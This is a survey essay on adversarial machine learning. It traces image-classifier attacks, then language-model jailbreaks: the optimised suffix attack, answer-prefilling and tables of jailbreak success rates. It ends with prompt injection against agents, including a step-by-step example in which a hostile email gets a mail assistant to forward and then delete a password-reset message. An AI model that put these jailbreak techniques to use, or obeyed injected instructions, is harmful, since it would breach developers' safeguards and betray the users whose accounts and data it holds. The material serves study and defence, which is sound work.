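People watching a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they don't mind if the picture is visibly cropped. Other attackers may prefer a subtle change, but if it fails they can try an obvious one or start from a different image. The criticism did not apply to earlier research on spam and malware, which had started from real attackers.

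Papers on defences often cited the danger of altered stop signs. But someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also blows signs over, so designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. Their attack could change the background by any amount but had to leave the digit and a narrow margin around it alone. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no access to the network's parameters or training data.

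### Whether a defence can make a system less secure

An attacker can also submit ordinary images until the system misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack and pointed out that many defences make it easier because they lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified images. They concluded that developers should assume a loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure.

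Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, and the paper includes his reply. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The images that the single-step attack produces are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, but an attacker can make one from almost any photograph. He proposed choosing a model according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. If p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, and all errors are equally costly, a defence is worthwhile when

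p × gain in accuracy under attack > (1 − p) × loss in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network on clean images by 7.9 percentage points, but the network kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they reported. If a network without this training gets nothing right under that attack, the defence is worthwhile when attackers send more than about 15% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues report a threshold of 7.1% for another defence. A spam filter could easily receive that share of its inputs from attackers, but an app that sorts holiday photographs would not.

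### What companies and attackers were doing

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for Microsoft. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would harm them most, six named theft of the model, and two named adversarial examples. None named adversarial examples in the physical world. One security analyst was more worried about malware and targeted fraudulent emails, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject.

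The interviews are better evidence of what organisations worried about than of what attackers did. Most of the security engineers had no way to detect an attack on a model, so they could not have reported one. The organisations had no cars or drones, which may explain why none chose physical attacks.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of actual attacks. They found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to find websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined 100 evasive pages. The attackers had used simple tricks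 such as cropping, masking and stretching logos, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a Microsoft report.

This sample could have missed more sophisticated attacks. An optimised attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, can make a model confidently wrong, and a page that fooled the detector this way would not be among the uncertain ones sampled. In the slides for their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

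Their evidence on attackers' effort and expense is more convincing. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

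Researchers also tended to test a model on its own, while companies use models as parts of larger systems. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, and the first ones blocked automated activity, including attacks that rely on many queries. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that black-box attacks worked less well on commercial cloud services than research papers had reported.

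Some real products failed in the way researchers had predicted. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. In one, researchers noticed that the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent it many emails, trained a substitute model on the scores, and used the substitute to design emails that evaded the real one. This is essentially the method that Papernot and colleagues had published in 2016. Only one of the four cases involved criminals, and their method was cruder. In 2018, two fraudsters in China fooled a face-recognition system with high-definition photographs, a deepfake app and a phone modified to bypass its camera, then issued fake tax invoices.

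### The case for studying small changes

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued in 2019 that robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness to more realistic attacks. An attacker who is free to change a picture in any way that keeps its content can also make a tiny change.

That argument doesn't show that progress on the small-change problem leads to progress on the larger one, and the MNIST result suggests that it doesn't. Goodfellow and colleagues had intended the small-change problem as a toy version whose solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, he and his fellow critics wrote that the best solutions did not seem to carry over.

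An advantage of the toy problem was that success could be measured. A program can check whether every colour value stayed within 8/255 of the original, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a picture still shows the same person or whether a voice message would arouse suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues admitted this difficulty. Exact rules also let researchers prove that defences failed, and by mid-2018 they had done so for 18. With a vaguer standard, the defences' creators could have disputed every failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues still recommend precisely defined problems for scientific work in *Position* (2026), though they consider the toy problem largely unsolved.

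Researchers disagreed less about the scientific value of the work. Gilmer and colleagues directed their criticism at papers that claimed to improve security, and suggested presenting the work as machine-learning research instead. An error that no criminal would exploit can still reveal how a network works. For example, Ilyas and colleagues used small perturbations to show that networks rely on predictive patterns that people can't see.

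The worst-case argument matters most for safety, because it applies even if there is no attacker. An attack can find failures too rare for random tests to reveal but that still matter in a widely used system. If people use a system a billion times a day, a one-in-a-billion failure will happen about once a day. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini extends the argument to the worry that a model might learn by itself to deceive its user. If someone deliberately trying to make the model deceive its user can't succeed, the model is unlikely to do it by chance.

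Testing for the worst case only works if the attack is strong and the search covers the conditions the system will meet. Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures the worst case over a set of tiny pixel changes, which leaves out most of what can go wrong in ordinary use, such as fog. The worst-case argument is therefore a good reason to attack systems before releasing them, but a weaker reason to concentrate on small pixel changes.

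### How the field grew and what it rewarded

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. It had more than 1,000 entries in November 2019, when he last updated his reading guide to the subject (Carlini, 2018). In his later talk, he put the total at over 9,000 papers in ten years. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda's continuation added 2,806 papers in about a year, but that count is approximate because an automatic classifier selects the papers.

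The standard rules made it easy to write another paper, because the image collections were public and researchers could compare a new defence with the previous one by a single number. A higher number was enough to get many defences published, but checking one could take an expert days, and few people did it. Carlini and Wagner wrote all three papers that overturned the 18 defences, one of them with Athalye. Carlini and Tramèr were in the small team that broke another 13 in 2020. A defence's reputation therefore depended partly on whether one of a handful of people had examined it.

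By 2023, attacks seemed easier to publish than defences, at least in computer security. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences that year. They blame reviewers who distrusted every new defence because so many earlier ones had failed. In one case from 2020, reviewers wanted a better adaptive attack but did not reply when asked how to design one. But the count doesn't show how many defence papers were submitted, and the reviewers had good reason to be suspicious.

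The RobustBench leaderboard made defences easier to compare, but it kept attention on a few fixed limits on how much an attacker could change an input. Gilmer and colleagues had already called the dominance of a single metric "disquieting" in 2018. Carlini recalls that in 2020 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed likely to reach about 90% within a few years. Instead it levelled off in the low seventies. He suspects that the problem was too hard, because it assumed an attacker who had full access to the model and could alter any pixel. The standard threat model was unrealistic in two opposite ways, since real attackers can usually change much more of the input but know much less about the model.

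### Which criticisms held up

Eykholt and colleagues concluded in 2024 that work on defences had "stalled", partly because researchers assumed attackers could do too much and defenders too little. Kevin Eykholt had led the 2017 stop sign study, which the new paper cites as an example of an attack that assumes unrealistic access. The paper's main example is a 2023 attack on a model that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack requires a doctor or nurse to know the model's parameters and at least 30% of a week's access requests, or about 24,700. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests.

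They argued that companies should defend the whole system, for example by watching for the many similar queries that an attack sends. In a test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, a black-box attack succeeded in all 100 trials without monitoring, but in only 13 with a detector that looked for near-identical queries. The detector raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands. But it stored only the last 50 queries, so an attacker who sent enough harmless queries between the attack queries nearly always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't detect an attack on a substitute model that the attacker runs elsewhere.

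Language models soon gave millions of people a reason to try to fool an AI system. The main criticism from 2018 held up well, because a person who wants a chatbot to break its rules can type anything and doesn't have to stay close to an original text. Apruzzese and colleagues were also right about simple methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that Microsoft's testers could trick many vision models with basic changes, and that hand-written prompts were highly effective against language models.

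The view that these attacks were futuristic held up less well. It was a fair description of most companies' problems in 2020 but a poor prediction of later ones. The complaint about strict reviewers also looks weaker now, because many defences for language models later failed against adaptive attacks, as defences for image classifiers had.

Real attackers still seem to rarely use gradients, at least against systems that detect network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone having done so. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. Attackers can therefore find weaknesses without gradients, though the search is slower.

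## How language models changed the problem, 2022 to 2026

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A model trained only to continue internet text does not reliably refuse dangerous requests, so developers train chatbots further on example conversations and on people's ratings of their answers. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users found ways around the refusals, for example by claiming to be researchers who needed samples of what a chatbot should not say. An input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse is usually called a jailbreak.

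A jailbreak is an adversarial example, but it doesn't fit the definition that researchers used for images. An image attack starts from a particular picture and succeeds if a small change produces a wrong label. A jailbreak needs no original input. If G(X) is the model's answer to a text X, the attacker looks for

any X for which G(X) is harmful

This definition has no norm or perturbation budget. Researchers working on images had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because a large enough change could alter its correct label. A developer who never wants a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb needs no such limit, because the rule should hold for every input. The attacker is usually the user, but a model that reads other people's material is also open to prompt injection, where the attacker puts instructions in that material.

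### Text attacks that missed known solutions

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether automated attacks could make chatbots produce a chosen toxic phrase. The attacks could add up to 30 tokens after the user's question. The stronger of two existing methods succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2 and 61% against LLaMA, neither of which had safety training. It succeeded 8% of the time against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training.

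To test whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built problems that they knew had solutions. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 output next. After "Barack", for instance, the model almost always outputs "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it may output a closing bracket. Each rare output became a target, and the attack had to find text that produced it. The stronger method solved 11% of these problems and the other solved 3%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 31% and 10%. The low success rate against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that the model was robust.

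Some chatbots also accept images, whose pixel values an attacker can adjust continuously. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the pixels by projected gradient descent, computing the gradient back through the language model to the image. With small changes to an image of random noise, they got toxic output every time from all four models they tested. They conjectured that a better search method would work as well on text.

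### Raising the probability of an agreeable opening

Another team, which included Carlini and Nasr, published such a method a month later. A harmful answer can take many forms, so the attacker can't specify a single target like "guacamole". Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, specified only the opening, in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to comply, since it chooses each token to fit the text so far. With x for the request, s for a string of tokens added after it, and t₁ to t_H for the tokens of the opening, the attack is

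choose s to minimise −log P(t₁, …, t_H | x + s)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.1%. If each token's probability rises to 95%, the probability of the whole opening rises to about 60%. The opening has to restate the request because the added text might otherwise change the subject to something harmless.

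The search uses the gradient to rank possible token swaps, as HotFlip did, then runs the model on a sample of the most promising ones and keeps the best, which produces a suffix that is mostly gibberish. Zou and colleagues found a single suffix by adding up the loss over 25 requests. It also worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 of 100 to Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta.

They then tried suffixes built on small open models against commercial chatbots. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each chatbot complied with.

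| Chatbot | Request alone | With one suffix built on four open models | With at least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna worked like the substitute models that Papernot and colleagues trained on a target's labels. After a point, running the search longer made the suffixes transfer less well, much as many-step image attacks transferred less well than single-step ones.

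People were still better at this than the program. One of the researchers took the requests that the program had failed to get past GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and got nearly all of them through.

Whether some models refuse a harmful request still depends heavily on how their answer begins. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a Chinese model on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer.

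### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defences for language models "is not making any progress". They think robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than for image models.

A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Even people may not be able to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. Researchers working on images also shared the same problem, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, whereas studies of chatbots allow very different attacks. Some let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless with an image classifier, which anyone can ruin by retraining, but a retrained chatbot may still give out dangerous information even if it has become worse at everything else. Other attacks count as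 successes but give the user nothing new, such as getting a chatbot to repeat a harmful text that the user already had.

Finding the worst case is also harder. Gradient attacks on images beat anything people could find by hand. With text, the gradient only estimates the effect of swapping one token for another, and the attack optimises for an agreeable opening, which is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. People do better with role play, long conversations and persuasion, which are difficult to turn into an optimisation problem. This makes defence harder too, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack to train against and a certified defence needs a limit on what the attacker can input. Developers therefore mostly train against attacks they already know.

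To evaluate an attack, researchers usually have another language model judge whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges often count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and that attackers can fool them too. A defence that includes a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. The defence must also leave the chatbot useful, since a model can be perfectly safe by refusing everything. Outsiders often can't repeat a test because companies change their models without announcing it.

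Judges can disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five models from five companies review 6,840 apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's models. One judge classified 20% as harmful and another 66.5%. Even a truly harmful answer may be of poor quality, because a complicated jailbreak can distract the model from the task. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but by only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Counting successful jailbreaks therefore overstates the danger from weak models more than from strong ones.

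Researchers have also lost one of their best checks for a faulty test. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it failed, the attack was faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that attacks on chatbots already have no such limit and still often fail without a lot of human effort. When an attack fails, researchers can no longer use this check to tell whether the model is robust or the attacker didn't try hard enough.

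### Reasons to think the problem is easier

Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views, including the view that forbidding a behaviour should be easier than classifying correctly. A classifier needs the label "guacamole" for real guacamole, so its developer can't ban the label to stop a cat picture from receiving it. But a chatbot should never give instructions for making explosives, so its developer could check every answer for them, however the user asked. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, and that a user can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions. They also compare methods that look for signs of harmful output inside a model to the detectors for adversarial images, which later attacks defeated. The argument for forbidding seems strongest for topics with few legitimate uses, and weaker for subjects like computer security,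 where attackers and defenders need much of the same information.

Others think researchers are finally working on the right problem. Researchers could have set an artificial limit on attacks against chatbots, such as a fixed number of added words, but they chose to study attackers who can type anything. On this view, the problem looks harder only because the old one left out most of what real attackers do. Studying unrestricted attackers answers the criticism that Gilmer and colleagues made in 2018, though it doesn't make the new problem easier to solve.

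A more practical view is that several imperfect safeguards together may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but worry that outsiders can't thoroughly test systems that are complicated and secret. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini suggests that text may be easier to defend than images, because a prompt might have a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary, while an image can have a million continuous values. However, he doubts that anyone could evaluate a defence for a language model as reliably as he can evaluate one for images.

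Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues say this may be true of average attacks, but they see little improvement in the worst case. Researchers can test whether robustness has improved by varying model size or reasoning time, or by comparing successive versions of a model.

### Larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had learned a simple classification task, so a program could check their answers. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size. Size helped consistently when safety-trained models were tested on harmful requests.

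In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but none of their models had reached that point.

The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 50% success rate. The table gives this amount for two versions of the same model family, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

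| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a suffix | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| A second model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters, which the gradient search has to do over a hundred times per step. An attacker can avoid most of that computation by using templates, which still succeeded against the larger model 94% of the time within ten tries. The type of training also mattered. Another model withstood the templates about half the time after its first stage of further training, but only 10% of the time after its last.

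### More time to reason

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason step by step before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning made two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried, for example, to make the model answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked better, but the success rate for an attack of any given length tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all. More reasoning usually helped even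 against attackers who used gradients to adjust the model's internal representation of the passage, which ordinary users can't do.

The result did not carry over to requests for harmful help. An automated attacker that could reword its requests succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information, which the model's rules allowed but the test's grader still counted as harmful. They compare the model to a judge in court, who may apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't fix a vague one.

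Tests with people showed a smaller effect than the arithmetic did. Forty testers who didn't know the reasoning level needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the middle three. When reused at other levels, successful prompts worked less often as reasoning increased, from 36% of the time at the lowest level to 19% at the highest.

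Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning can also make small open models more robust, but found that it makes them less robust if the attacker can access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so it supplements safety training more than it replaces it.

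### Successive versions

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that newer models resisted attacks better than older ones. The difference did not appear to come only from developers training the newer models on the public benchmark. Newer models kept most of their advantage on a new set of requests, and training two older models on the benchmark did not bring them level with the best newer ones. Still, 63% of attacks succeeded against two recent models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

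The best evidence of progress comes from tests by expert attackers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though they still succeeded against every system they tested. The improvement was also uneven. Testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance, so Davies attributes the gains to companies' work on safeguards.

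By July 2026, some models withstood a broad set of standard attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as prompts that work on over 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They combined known techniques, first at random and then with expert guidance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations |
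|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random search would find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The other two models' results of zero don't mean they were secure, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

Franco's study included such attacks and covered a much wider range of requests. He attacked three Claude models with a persuasive rewording of each request and with a search that revised its prompts in response to the target's answers. Together the two methods succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Robustness didn't improve steadily from one version to the next, but Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Simple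 disguises such as ciphers and fixed role-play scripts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against the two models he tested them on, consistent with Timm and colleagues' results.

An update can also make a model more robust in one way and less in another. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-3.5. The version that refused the most jailbreaks was the worst at classifying sentences, with or without an attack, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

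"Not making any progress" is too strong if progress includes making attacks harder. Security engineers often rate a system by the effort needed to break it, and raising that effort from minutes to hours will stop some attackers. But the gains are largest on the few topics where companies have worked hardest, and Rando and colleagues are right about the worst case, since a determined attacker still gets through.

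### The case for simpler problems

In his talk, Carlini warned alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, that a chatbot can seem safe when people ask it ordinary questions and still fail when someone searches for a way around its training. His own field had written thousands of papers about a small, precisely defined problem without solving it, and the alignment problem was larger and vaguer. He advised them to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first, because otherwise ["you're going to lose"].

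Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to divide the problem into parts they can measure. Many benchmarks combine several kinds of harm in one score. Some include copyright violations, for example, but not every developer trains its models to avoid copying text, so a low score may reflect a developer's choice rather than poor robustness. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each kind of harm separately, on open models that others can also test, with shared leaderboards. Rando and colleagues also recommend precisely defined problems for scientific work, but see value in showing that a real product fails even when nobody can define the harm exactly.

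Limiting each pixel's change to 8/255 gave image researchers a precise problem, but solutions to it didn't carry over to more realistic attacks. Zaremba and colleagues had the same difficulty with reasoning. They could measure how much it helped on arithmetic tasks, which had exact answers, but the benefit largely disappeared on harmful requests.

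## Why a tricked agent does more harm than a tricked chatbot

In most jailbreaks, the person who tricks the chatbot is the one who gets the answer. An agent also reads text that strangers wrote, such as emails and web pages, and can act on it by sending a message or running a program. The attacker may therefore be someone the user doesn't know, and the attack usually harms the user.

### How prompt injection got its name

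In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, followed instructions in a text it was supposed to translate into French. The text contained an instruction to output a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the prompt included a long warning about such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

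The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A site might insert the name a visitor types into a prewritten command, such as one that looks up that user. A visitor who adds a command after the name can then make the database delete its records. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command.

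Developers who built on GPT-3 were joining strings in the same way, and Willison hoped for the same solution, with one input for instructions and another for data. But one version of GPT-3 already had both inputs, and it still followed instructions placed in the data. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models were then designed.

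The early cases were mostly embarrassing. In the same week as Willison's post, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and one user got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

### Instructions and data in one text

The attacker in these cases typed directly into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker can instead put instructions in a web page, email or document and wait for somebody else's model to read them. They called this indirect prompt injection.

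They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Invisible instructions on the page could steer it. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page. In one test, the hidden instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot asked the researcher playing the user about plans for the next day, then about work, and eventually recommended a link containing the name it had learned. The instructions had set the goal, but the model chose how to persuade the user. Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less reliable. Instructions in a software package could influence Copilot's suggestions, but much less so in larger programs.

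These attacks work because a language model has only one input, a sequence of tokens. The software around an agent puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the result of every tool call into that sequence, with markers between the parts. The model computes each new token from the whole sequence. Training can make it favour instructions from the developer and the user, but this is a learned tendency, like a classifier's tendency to label cats correctly. An attacker can look for inputs for which it fails.

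A rule to ignore all instructions except the user's would not work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and noted that agents often need to act on what they read, for example by following a project's configuration file. The model therefore has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow. Attackers don't need much mathematics to exploit this. Of the 37 papers on attacks in the review, 23 relied on hand-written templates, text generated by another model or encoding tricks, and only nine assumed access to the model's parameters.

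### Chatbot and agent compared

Willison coined the term for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text, but many people now use it for jailbreaks too. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection, because they don't mind if a chatbot embarrasses the company that made it. The typical cases differ in almost every respect that matters for harm:

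| Question | Jailbroken chatbot | Agent under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text? | Usually the user | A stranger, in material that the agent reads |
| Who is harmed? | Other people, if the user acts on the answer | Usually the user or the user's employer |
| What does the output do? | Nothing until a person uses it | Sends, buys, deletes or runs something |
| Who checks it first? | The person who reads it | Often nobody |
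| Can anyone undo it? | The reader can ignore it | Rarely, for leaked data or a cryptocurrency payment |
| Does it last or spread? | It usually ends with the conversation | It can remain in memory or reach other agents |

Greshake and colleagues showed that an injection can last and spread, using a mock assistant with an invented mailbox, address book and notes. In one test, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then followed the injected text again, which only made it talk like a pirate. In another test, an email written in ordinary language got the assistant to read the address book and forward the email so that other people's assistants would read it too, which is how a computer worm spreads.

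Researchers have since made injections persist in real products. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* reports that Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, used an email to plant "malicious memories" in ChatGPT that could affect later sessions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes another demonstration, in which a single click on a prepared ChatGPT link could create a new agent that had the victim's identity and access to company systems and remained after the click.

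### From a hostile email to a stolen account

Suppose an office worker asks her assistant every morning to summarise her new mail. The assistant can read, send and delete messages. The attack below follows an example of Willison's:

1. An attacker asks an online shop to reset the worker's password, and the shop emails her a reset link. The attacker also sends her an email with a passage addressed to her assistant. It states that she wants her password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted.
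2. She asks for her summary. The model outputs a call to the mail tool, and the software adds the new messages to the model's text.
3. That text now contains her request and the attacker's passage. If the model treats the passage as her wish, its next output is a command to forward the shop's email.
4. The software runs the command, because she has allowed the assistant to send mail. The model then outputs a command to delete the email, and the software runs that too.
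5. She reads a summary that mentions neither message, while the attacker uses the link to choose a new password.

Only the third step contains a mistake. The mail server receives valid commands from an authorized program, so it carries them out. If a chatbot without tools made the same mistake, the worst result would be an odd sentence in the summary.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to the file that held the computer's billing records. Users did not have that permission, but one of them told the compiler to put its output in that file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler used its own authority to carry out the user's instruction, just as the email assistant uses its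 owner's authority to carry out a stranger's request.

Programs other than language models can be confused deputies, and an agent can be one even if nobody injects any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the assistant didn't check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

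### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. The agent is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and some way to send information out. Access to a mailbox gives an agent all three. So did a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because it could open private projects, read public reports that anyone can file, and publish changes.

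Stolen data can leave by a route that is hard to spot. When a program loads a picture from the web, it sends the picture's address to a server, and that address can contain stolen data. Willison lists 14 products in which researchers found flaws of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025, including several from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route. That stopped the theft but did not make the models any harder to trick, and users who connect tools from different companies can open a new route without noticing.

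The test covers only theft. An agent that can make payments, delete files or run programs can do damage without seeing any private data.

### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker can send a hostile email to thousands of people or keep trying one person. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

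If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). It passes 50% at 139 attempts and 99% before 1,000. Willison notes that sellers of protective filters often advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If the other 5% all succeed, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts.

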